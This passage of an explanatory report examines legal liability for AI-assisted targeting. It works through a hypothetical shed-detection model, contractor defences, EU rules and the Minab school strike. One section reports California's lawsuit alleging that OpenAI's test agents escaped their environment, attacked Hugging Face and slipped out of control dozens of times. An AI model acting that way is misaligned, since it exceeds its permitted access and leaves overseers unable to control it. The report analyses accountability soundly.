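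Suppose instead that an engineer tests the model on banks, sees it flag half the sheds, and deletes the results to save the contract. The commander is still innocent, so a prosecutor might argue that the engineer committed the crime through the commander. The Rome Statute already allows convictions for committing a crime through an innocent person. Zamani describes a similar proposal by the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who would treat an autonomous weapon as an "unwitting intermediary" for a person who had enough control and foresaw the likely result. But the prosecutor would still have to prove the engineer's intent, and an engineer who hides a defect usually hopes it will never matter. The engineer was reckless, and it is disputed whether recklessness is ever enough at the ICC.

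Scharf and Bazzy's idea of "digital subordinates" would lower that standard for engineers, with the difficulties described earlier.

### Is a trained model a defective product?

Under product liability law, manufacturers pay for the harm that defective products cause. American courts recognise a manufacturing defect when one item departs from its design, as a cracked rotor blade does. The maker is liable even if it took every care. A design defect affects every item, and many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, a test close to ordinary negligence. A product can also be defective because it lacks a proper warning.

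The launcher model fits these categories awkwardly. Every copy has the same weights, so its reliance on banks looks like a design defect, although nobody designed that reliance. If the labellers had mislabelled a batch of pictures, contrary to their instructions, the result would look more like a manufacturing defect.

Some American plaintiffs already treat learned behaviour as design. Florida has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT and, according to PPC Land, describes the flattery of one version, GPT-4o, as a designed feature. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private claimant pleads negligence, as well as strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. These are only allegations, and American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

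The safer design in the farm-shed case would have been a training set with several hundred more pictures of banks without launchers. A rule of thumb from the American judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a barge, helps decide whether leaving them out was careless:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the extra pictures and tests would have cost $20,000, and a court values the twelve deaths at $120 million. The integrator was careless if leaving them out created more than a 1 in 6,000 chance of such a strike. Juries don't do this calculation, and the value of a life is disputed, but the precaution was so cheap that the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figures.

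The army could also make a claim against the developer if the model fell short of the contract. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the American military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that a person wrongly targeted by a system has "no real legal recourse". Special legal defences for military suppliers are the main reason for that pessimism.

### The duty to warn

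A supplier must generally warn expected users of foreseeable risks that make a product unreasonably dangerous, as Justice Hecht of the Texas Supreme Court put it. Here the expected user is the army, because a farm worker could not make use of a warning about a targeting system. One sentence would have been enough: "Trained only on launchers at permanent bases and not tested on farmland." The army already knew that AI makes mistakes, so a general notice saying so would have added nothing.

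The families would also have to show that a warning would have prevented the strike. The integrator could argue that its warning would have gone in the annex that the configuring unit never read. The families could reply that the integrator should have put the warning on the alert screen, where the operator and the commander would see it.

The closest American authority for the base-model maker is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*. Companies had sold the navy pumps, turbines and other equipment without asbestos. The navy added asbestos parts, and sailors later fell ill. The court ruled that a maker must warn users if its product requires a part that makes the combined product dangerous, the maker knows or has reason to know of the danger, and it has no reason to think users will realise it. The ruling covers only maritime law, but a base model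 is similarly incomplete until an integrator adds data. The model does not require a lopsided set of pictures, though, so its maker would probably owe no warning about earth banks.

### The government contractor defence

A Marine co-pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea during training. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, because water pressure held an outward-opening hatch shut. The military's contract required it to open outwards. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that state law must sometimes be set aside in such cases. People cannot sue the government for its discretionary choice of a helicopter design. If they could sue the manufacturer for that choice, the manufacturer would raise its prices and the government would pay anyway.

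The contractor has a defence against a claim of defective design if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The court gave the example of an air-conditioning unit. If the government specifies only how much cooling it needs, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still add a safety feature that state law requires, so the defence does not apply. It also generally does not apply to a stock model that the government orders from a catalogue.

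A general language model that an army buys off the shelf is a stock model. The launcher model is closer to the air conditioner, because the army asked for a result and let the integrator choose the pictures. A contract that required 98% accuracy but did not mention backgrounds would therefore give the integrator little protection.

### Can anyone specify what a model will learn?

A contract can specify the training pictures, the type of network and the settings that engineers use to build a model. An army could even approve the finished weights, number by number. That would be the most precise specification possible, but an official who read every number would still not learn how the model treats earth banks. The defence exists to protect the government's considered choices, and approving a file that nobody can interpret is hardly a considered choice. After five navy divers died in a submarine's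 diving chamber, a federal appeals court ruled in 1989 that officials who rubber-stamp a contractor's drawings have not approved the design in the sense the defence requires.

A contract can also specify behaviour, usually as a required score on a set of test pictures, but this always leaves most of the behaviour unspecified. The number of possible grey pictures of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has more than 24,000 digits. Most of these would be meaningless noise, but a test set of 2,000 pictures still covers only a tiny part of the pictures a camera might take. A model that responds only to banks scores 98.5% on the integrator's pictures, so it would meet a contract that required 98%.

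The army can be much more precise about a particular kind of scene. Suppose the contract allows the model to flag up to 2% of farm buildings beside banks, tests show that it meets this limit, and the shed is one of the 2%. The families would then be challenging the army's decision about how much risk to accept, which is the kind of decision the Supreme Court meant to protect.

| What the contract said | Would the defence probably succeed? |
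|---|---|
| Supply your standard model | No |
| Reach 98% accuracy on pictures from the bases | No, because it left the choice of training pictures to the integrator |
| Train only on these 2,000 pictures, which the army supplies | Yes, if the integrator passed on any dangers it knew of |
| Flag at most 2% of farm buildings beside banks, and the model met the limit | Yes, on the same condition |
| Flag at most 2% of farm buildings beside banks, and the model flagged 50% | No, because the model did not conform |

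Courts have not settled how the government contractor defence treats a flaw that nobody chose. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* lists the treatment of manufacturing defects among the questions that *Boyle* left to the lower courts. A batch of wrong labels in a model's training data might raise the same question.

The warning condition is meant to stop suppliers from hiding what they know. But it covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about, so it gives suppliers a reason not to look for dangers, as do criminal rules that require knowledge. The integrator knew that its pictures all came from permanent bases. The procurement office never asked about this, but a court might hold the integrator's silence against it.

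### Iran Air 655 and Bagram

Relatives of some of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States for negligence. They also sued several companies that had helped build the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes, alleging that design defects had contributed to the crew's mistake. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims. Judge Reinhardt (1992), in *Koohi v. United States of America*, thought that courts could judge such a case, but that Congress had barred it through the Federal Tort Claims Act's exception for wartime combat activities, which in his view applied even without a declaration of war.

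Reinhardt gave three reasons for this exception. First, Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in combat. Second, war has countless innocent victims, and it would make little sense to compensate only those harmed by negligence. Third, few Americans would want to punish their own troops for mistakes the troops made while defending themselves. The court then also barred suits against the manufacturers. It reasoned that the forces owed no duty of care to the people they attacked, and that allowing such suits would create one.

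The first and third reasons do not fit manufacturers well. A gunner may have seconds to decide, whereas the integrator's engineers had months and worked in safety. Fear of a lawsuit might have led them to test the model on a few more images, which would not have slowed anyone in combat.

Other courts went further and protected contractors who worked alongside the military in a war zone, although the Congressional Research Service noted significant disagreement about the scope of that protection. The Supreme Court took up the question in a case about a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in November 2016. The bomber, a Taliban operative who worked there under a contractor, Fluor, killed five people and wounded 17. Army investigators mainly blamed Fluor, which had let him borrow tools he didn't need and walk around the base unescorted for nearly an hour. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old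 soldier who had confronted the bomber, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries and sued Fluor for negligence.

A lower court had dismissed the case because it arose from combatant activities under military command. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* describes the question as whether to extend *Boyle* to conduct that breached the contract and violated military orders. Six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices refused to do so in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on 22 April 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the very thing that the lawsuit challenges. Any federal interest in keeping state law off the battlefield bars a claim only where the conduct "can reasonably be considered the military's own". The army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told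 Fluor to leave them unsupervised. Hencely's case can now continue, though he still has to prove it.

The ruling gives each side in the farm shed case an argument. The integrator would say the families are really challenging the strike, which was the army's decision. The families would say they are challenging the choice of training pictures, a choice nobody in the army made or approved. Thomas's reasoning favours the families. But the majority did not discuss *Koohi*, and Hencely was an American soldier injured by an enemy, not a foreign civilian attacked by American forces. A court could follow *Hencely* and still hold that nobody owes a duty of care to people hit by a strike.

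Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, objected that a contractor in Fluor's position will defend itself by blaming the military, leaving a jury to judge wartime decisions. The integrator here would do the same, asking why the configuring unit ignored the annex and why the commander didn't wait for the drone. The government could refuse to release secret evidence about the strike, which sometimes ends a case. Alito also pointed out that the Bagram case might depend on Afghan law, and a court hearing the families' claim might likewise have to apply the law of the country where the shed stood.

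Morrison Foerster (2026), an American law firm that represents contractors, describes the ruling as replacing a categorical rule with an inquiry into what the contractor did. Miller & Chevalier, another such firm, says in *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* that the ruling weakens defences on which contractors have long relied. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) says contractors are likely to reconsider their risks and prices. If they charge more, taxpayers will pay for some of the compensation. Developers would still have a reason to test their models, because a company with fewer faults to pay for can offer a lower price. Congress could also protect suppliers by statute, as it already does for contractors in atomic weapons testing.

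### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and companies can be liable for deaths and injuries without proof of carelessness. Claimants must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Judges can order the company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. This would help families who can't retrain a model.

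The directive excludes free software that developers supply outside a business, and some nuclear accidents, but it does not exclude military products. A European integrator could therefore face a claim over the farm shed, but there are two large uncertainties. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and no court has decided what a bystander can expect from a system for finding targets. The rules on which country's law applies may also exclude European law when the victims live and die outside the Union.

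If the directive did apply, it would divide liability quite differently from American law. The commander's carelessness would not reduce what the integrator owed to the families. The integrator could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but the research on shortcuts was already public. The base-model maker would count as a component manufacturer and would have a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product. An army that substantially retrained the model could become the manufacturer, but moving the model to farmland would not make it one.

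The EU's AI Act does exclude systems that companies sell, or armies use, only for military, defence or national security purposes. For high-risk civilian systems, such as some of those used in policing, the act sets standards for training data and requires technical documentation and automatic logs. The maker of a purely military launcher model has none of these duties under the act, so the records an investigator would need may exist only if the contract or national rules required them. The exclusion also makes the families' claim harder to prove. Under the directive, the breach of a mandatory safety rule is itself a reason to presume a defect, but the families cannot rely on a breach of the act if it does not apply.

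The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A base model on general sale is still subject to the act's documentation rules for general-purpose models. If the army lent the launcher system to the police, the act would apply to that use.

### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit about a civilian accident raises the same question of whether a company should have foreseen an act that nobody instructed. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. KQED reports that the company had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. Hundreds of AI agents running on the models did both, attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days.

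On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards it uses in its public products, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

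Bonta argues that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of event, not that anyone there could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. The argument about the farm shed also concerns a kind of event, but the earlier escapes make Bonta's argument much stronger. The integrator could have learned of the risk from published research, whereas OpenAI allegedly had evidence about its own models.

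California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the safety of the community. It wants a court order to change the company's practices, repayment of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of these remedies would compensate a victim. California courts have accepted similar claims before. In 2017 an appeal court upheld part of a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was harmful.

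OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards since the attack and published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta, however, alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by withholding details of the other incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

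Arguing that every lab has the problem could hurt OpenAI as much as help it, because it suggests that the company was no more careless than its competitors but also that it knew what might happen. American courts don't accept common practice as a complete excuse. In 1932 Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios.

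The case has only just begun, and no court had yet ruled on the claims when Bonta wrote in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI faces many other suits. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight new ones by other states and five by private plaintiffs in October, many of them similar to earlier claims against Meta over social media.

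Even a clear win for California would settle only part of the question for military suppliers. OpenAI was both developer and deployer because it trained the models, chose the test and ran it, and no customer or commander intervened between its decisions and the attack. The integrator in the farm-shed case could still point to an army that moved its model and to an officer who approved the strike.

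## Who was held responsible in the 2026 Iran war?

The American air campaign in Iran involved AI developers, the military that used their systems, and the commanders who approved the strikes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 157 people, most of them children. Almost eight months later, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry or named anyone responsible.

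American forces relied on the Maven targeting system, so Minab is the closest real case to the farm shed example. But the known fault is an outdated record. People had listed the school building as part of a naval base, and nobody corrected the entry after it became a school. Nobody has shown that a trained model mistook the school for a base because of something in its training data.

### What Maven does and what Claude added

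The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest. Google worked on it but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after thousands of employees protested. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, now supplies the main product, the Maven Smart System. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how staff use it to plan strikes by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The system can suggest targets, help rank them, and compare options for fuel and munitions.

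Maven's trained models include image-recognition networks, which look for objects in pictures, and a general language model, which reads text. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in one American corps correctly identified objects such as tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. The networks may have improved a lot since then, but the drop in snow is the same kind of failure as the one at the farm shed, where new surroundings exposed a weakness.

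The language model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Accounts of its role conflict. Albergotti reported on 18 March that Claude quickly scanned and summarised documents, and that language models were still far from being able to make targeting decisions. The Decoder reported that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials attributed the choice of top-priority targets to Maven as a whole.

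These accounts may partly describe the same thing, because people sometimes use the language model's name for the whole system. The difference matters for Anthropic's share of responsibility, because a model that summarises reports about a site has not proposed attacking it. However, a summary that leaves out the word "school" could still lead an officer to approve the strike.

### The limits that Anthropic wanted

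In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use Claude for either, but that it must be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Hegseth had demanded this of suppliers generally in his January 2026 strategy.

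Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that act without human control, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. He also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a "supply chain risk". Congress created that designation mainly to keep out suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, so the military still had it when the war began a day later.

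Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. As of that ruling, Anthropic could work for other agencies but not on Pentagon contracts. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy by limiting suppliers' power over systems they have sold.

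Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the strike on the school, even if the company had won the argument over them. The strike did not involve surveillance in the United States, and nobody has reported that a weapon chose the target without human approval.

The dispute raises the general question of whether a supplier that limits some uses of its model becomes responsible for the uses it allows. Arguably it does, because a company that can cut off a customer has some of the control that blame requires. If it forbids autonomous weapons because its model is unreliable, it also admits that it knows about the unreliability, and a lawyer for victims could quote that admission.

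But a supplier that bans two uses of its model does not thereby vouch for all the others. It may be unable to see how an army uses the model on classified networks, or to know that a particular strike depends on it. A rule that made suppliers liable for everything they had not forbidden would also reward the company that sets no limits and asks no questions. It seems more reasonable to hold a supplier responsible for enforcing its limits as far as it can, and for disclosing the weaknesses that led it to set them.

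A buyer that refuses limits takes on more responsibility, though not all of it. Suppose the farm-shed integrator had offered a contract that banned use on farmland because nobody had tested the model there, and the army had crossed out the clause. The army would then have knowingly accepted the risk and could hardly blame the integrator for the model's use there. But if the integrator had agreed to "any lawful use" and not disclosed where its pictures came from, the army would have accepted a risk it knew nothing about, because permission to use a product lawfully includes no information about what the product gets wrong.

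A supplier's restrictions should be treated separately from its warnings. A restriction such as "You may not use this on farmland" limits what the army does, and a government may have good reasons to refuse such terms from a private company. A warning such as "We have not tested this on farmland" imposes no limits. The supplier should still give that warning if the government refuses the restriction, because the army still needs the information.

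### An old entry on a target list

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guards navy base. *When Intelligence Fails*, a Just Security legal analysis of 26 March, reports that between 2013 and 2016 a new fence separated the building from the base, the watchtowers were removed, and three public entrances opened. Somebody also marked out a sports field on the ground outside and painted the walls blue and pink. These changes were visible in public satellite images, and the school had been online for years. Albergotti's report places the school inside the Guards' compound, which fits the old layout better than the new one.

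The US military's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that label to draw up strike coordinates without checking it against newer pictures.

At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to *Los Angeles Times* reporting that The Decoder summarises. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The *New York Times* reported that the pictures used for the strike were seven years old.

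The DIA oversees the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. It also oversees the automated replacement, which is years behind schedule. The GAO pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

Here too, different people had the knowledge and the control. The analyst knew about the change but had no say over the strike, while the officers who planned it could have removed the building from the list but did not know it was a school. Unlike the pattern inside the launcher model, this information was in plain words, and a connection between two computer systems would have delivered it to the officers.

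The military had two later chances to catch the mistake. Former military leaders told Albergotti that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they would have asked for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. But reviewers who saw only the old information had little reason to ask. American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional procedure for testing the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that one former senior official thought it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone started it.

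The target was a building that could not move, which matters for the duty to take feasible precautions. A launcher may fire while a drone is on its way, but the school would have been in the same place a week later. If checking one site against public maps and business listings takes five minutes, checking 1,000 sites would take about 83 hours, or roughly one working day for ten people. Some sites would need far longer, but a first check would have taken little time compared with the years the Pentagon spent preparing the campaign. Reuters found the school by going through Iranian business listings.

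The speed of the campaign made such checks less likely. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Decoder, which also warned that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also described targeting as a dying career field and said he could barely find people for the work even in 2017.

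The Pentagon had also cut the staff who were supposed to protect civilians. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* says the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was cut by about 90%, and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties shrank from ten people to one. That team mainly reviewed strikes afterwards, so its cuts are less relevant to Minab. The centre worked on doctrine and procedures, so its cuts could have affected how carefully planners checked their lists, although nobody can be sure that a full staff would have found this entry.

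### The strike and the death toll

The missiles struck during morning lessons, between about 10:00 and 10:45, when 170 to 264 pupils were in the building. Just Security describes three hits in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Other accounts report two missiles. Officers had a chance to stop if they could see the result of the first hit before they released the next missile. If they had programmed every missile in advance, they had no such chance, and the question is why they planned the strike that way.

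Published death tolls vary, and the highest are mostly from the early months. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. In July, a CNN report carried by KEYT cited Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182.

More detailed counts were available by September. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The groups Shalev lists for the prosecutor's count add up to 155, one fewer than the total. State media's figure for children alone is higher than either total, so including or omitting parents and staff can't explain the gap.

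The September figures are more credible because they break down the deaths by group and nearly agree with each other. But they may not be fully independent, since Iran did not give the UN investigators the access they asked for and answered only about a quarter of their requests for information.

### Human error or too much reliance on AI?

Many people blamed AI soon after the strike, but Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed humans. Analysts had missed changes in the satellite pictures and had either overlooked public information about the school or not added it to the database. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can read far more than human analysts, and that even an internet search might have prevented the strike. When Just Security's analysis appeared eight days later, investigators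 were still examining whether an AI system had contributed, though officials had called that unlikely.

Bloomberg gave a different account in September. According to a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who listed outdated intelligence, old satellite pictures, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI among the causes. The newsletter's headline mentions only AI, although its text lists AI as one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made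 the final decision.

The two accounts agree that the label was wrong and that people had failed to correct it, but they differ on whether the software made the failure worse. Bloomberg's sources deserve somewhat more weight because they had worked on a months-long review, while Albergotti's spoke less than three weeks after the strike. All of the sources are anonymous, though, and the review is unpublished.

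"Over-reliance on AI" also describes what people did. If Maven read the DIA's label and put the building on a ranked list, it repeated a human error, and officers may then have assumed that the list had already been checked. Just Security suggests that software may have given the old label a "false aura of analytical confidence". This would be automation bias, though the machine would have passed on a wrong fact rather than learned a wrong pattern.

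| Reported failure | Who could have corrected it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The DIA still labelled the school as part of the base | The DIA | Press reports on the preliminary inquiry, March |
| The 2019 note stayed in an unconnected tool | The agencies that ran the tool and the database | The *Los Angeles Times*, as summarised by The Decoder |
| Nobody compared the label with recent pictures | Central Command | Press reports on the preliminary inquiry, March |
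| Too few staff worked on protecting civilians | The Pentagon's leaders | The cuts are documented; only Bloomberg's sources name them as a cause |
| Staff relied too much on AI | Central Command and the Pentagon's leaders | Bloomberg's sources, September |

If the label was the reason Maven recommended the school, the DIA would have prevented the recommendation by correcting the label in 2019, even if nobody had changed Maven's models. This case is therefore unlike an uninstructed recommendation such as the farm-shed one, where no database correction would have helped because the error was in the model's weights.

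A trained model may still have contributed in Minab. An image-recognition network might have failed to detect the painted sports field, or a language model might have left the school out of a summary. Nobody has published evidence of either. The operating logs would probably show whether a model contributed, since they should record what data Maven received, what it displayed and who approved the result. Until the Pentagon releases them, Minab is evidence about how an army maintains and checks its data, but provides very little evidence about developers' responsibility for the examples they use in training.

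One question about the software's design is whether Maven showed officers the age of a target entry, which is an obvious thing to display. If Maven had the date of last verification and did not display it, Palantir might share some responsibility for the layout of the screen. If Central Command chose to hide the date, or if the database did not record it, the fault would lie with the military. The contractor defence could also depend on why the date was missing from the screen.

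Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using more AI could help correct an overreliance on AI if the software is used to look for reasons not to strike. A program that compares each target with public maps can send a suspicious site back to a person, and a false alarm takes only some staff time. But officers may come to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a building is safe to hit.

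### Was the strike a war crime?

A Just Security analysis finds the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The information was years out of date, the building was a fixed target, and unclassified images showed its new use. This points to a breach by the United States. The analysis also notes that military lawyers who relied on the same label would not have found the mistake, which suggests a failure of the system more than of one person.

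A war crime is harder to establish. On the facts known in March, nobody in the targeting chain seemed to know that the building was a school, so according to Just Security, a charge of intentionally attacking a civilian object would fail under the Rome Statute. Marta Bo's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026) starts from the fact that the strike was aimed at the school itself, not at the base next door. That makes the legal question one of mistaken identity, as in the farm-shed case, rather than how much harm to bystanders was acceptable.

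In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran was harsher, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission thought American forces had aimed at the building deliberately, without the checks that would have revealed a school. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, it called this "beyond mere negligence" and held that the United States had acted recklessly. Recklessness was enough to convict Galić at the Yugoslavia tribunal, but it probably would not be enough at the ICC.

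Lawyers, including some who are sympathetic to the UN fact-finding mission's aims, have criticised its reasoning. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) is more critical, but says the United States, Israel and Iran all undoubtedly committed war crimes in the conflict.

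One difficulty is the choice of crime, because an indiscriminate attack is normally one that isn't aimed at a specific military target, such as shelling a whole town, and these missiles were aimed at one particular building. The mission could reply that an attack on a building nobody has verified isn't really aimed at a military target, but then almost any careless mistake about a target would count as indiscriminate.

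The other difficulty is identifying who was reckless. The mission's finding is against the United States as a whole, but a prosecutor would have to show that a particular officer knew the entry was old, or knew that nobody had checked it, and went ahead. The mission also had no American evidence. Shalev reports that its investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no answer. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is much lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

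No international court is likely to take the case. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court has jurisdiction only if Iran accepts it for these events or the Security Council refers the matter, and the United States can veto a referral. The treaty Iran relied on in past suits against the United States at the International Court of Justice ended in 2019.

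Command responsibility doesn't fill this gap in responsibility. According to Just Security, it probably wouldn't apply unless somebody had warned commanders about the wrong label. It also requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and an analyst's failure to update a database is not a war crime.

According to Just Security, the most realistic charge is dereliction of duty under American military law. A prosecutor would have to prove that somebody had a duty to keep the entry current or to check it, knew or should have known about the duty, and neglected it, but not that they intended to hit a school. But the charge applies only to uniformed personnel, and many of the DIA's analysts are civilians. A court-martial could therefore try an officer at Central Command for trusting the label, while the people who maintained it could at most lose their jobs.

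### What the parties said, and what followed

President Trump at first blamed Iran and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks, the type of missile that hit the school, though Iran is not known to have any. Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the White House press secretary said that the United States would not deliberately target a school, according to Lawfare. The Republican senator John Kennedy apologised and called the strike a mistake. Denying intent does not address the charge that nobody checked the target.

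An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit the site of the school. On 13 March Hegseth announced that Central Command had appointed an officer to investigate. Just Security identifies this as an administrative inquiry, which can gather facts and recommend action but cannot convict anyone. A general from outside the chain of command led it, and the plan was to interview everyone involved, from planners to those who fired. The findings reached Central Command in April. KEYT reports that an official later said publication was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers.

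That explanation is plausible, and it also describes the problem of many hands. If every layer contributed a little, the inquiry takes longer and each person's share of the blame looks smaller. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, without admitting fault.

Congress has received few answers to its questions. In March more than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in Iran and asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime. On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

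Rights groups held the military and the government more responsible than the software. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published on 12 March, treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions and calls for reform and accountability. In June, Amnesty International USA (2026) asked for truth, justice and reparations for the families, and complained that the authorities still had not explained who was responsible.

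Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British business, told the BBC that its military customers decide how to use its technology. Amodei's February statement, made before the war, also left military decisions to the government, apart from the two uses he refused. This position is reasonable for Minab, where the known fault was in the government's own data. It would be a poor defence if the fault were in a company's own model, because a customer can't make a sound decision about a weakness that only the developer could have found.

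After the UN mission published its findings, a State Department official said the administration did not find them credible. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that the Pentagon told CNN only that its investigation was continuing and that it had nothing to announce. The Pentagon had therefore announced no punishments and no payment to the families by 18 September, and its inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October. By comparison, the military published a version of its investigation into the Kunduz hospital strike and announced its penalties within seven months of the strike.

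## Whom do people blame in experiments?

Soon after the strike on the school in Minab, many people blamed AI, although the known mistake was in a record that people kept. In experiments that study such reactions with invented cases, people blame the humans in command of a machine for the harm it does, but they also blame the machine. In medical cases, they judge a doctor more harshly for wrongly overriding a machine than for wrongly following it. If people judge officers the same way, a commander who fears blame has a reason to approve whatever the software recommends.

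### One story with one changed detail

An experiment using the farm-shed case would have two versions of it, identical except that an analyst mistakes the shed for a launcher in one and a trained model does in the other. Each participant reads one version, chosen at random, and rates how much blame the commander, the operator and the integrator deserve, on a scale such as 1 to 7. If the commander's average score differs between the versions by more than chance would explain, the switch from analyst to model caused the difference. Each party usually gets a separate score, so a participant can blame everybody heavily or nobody.

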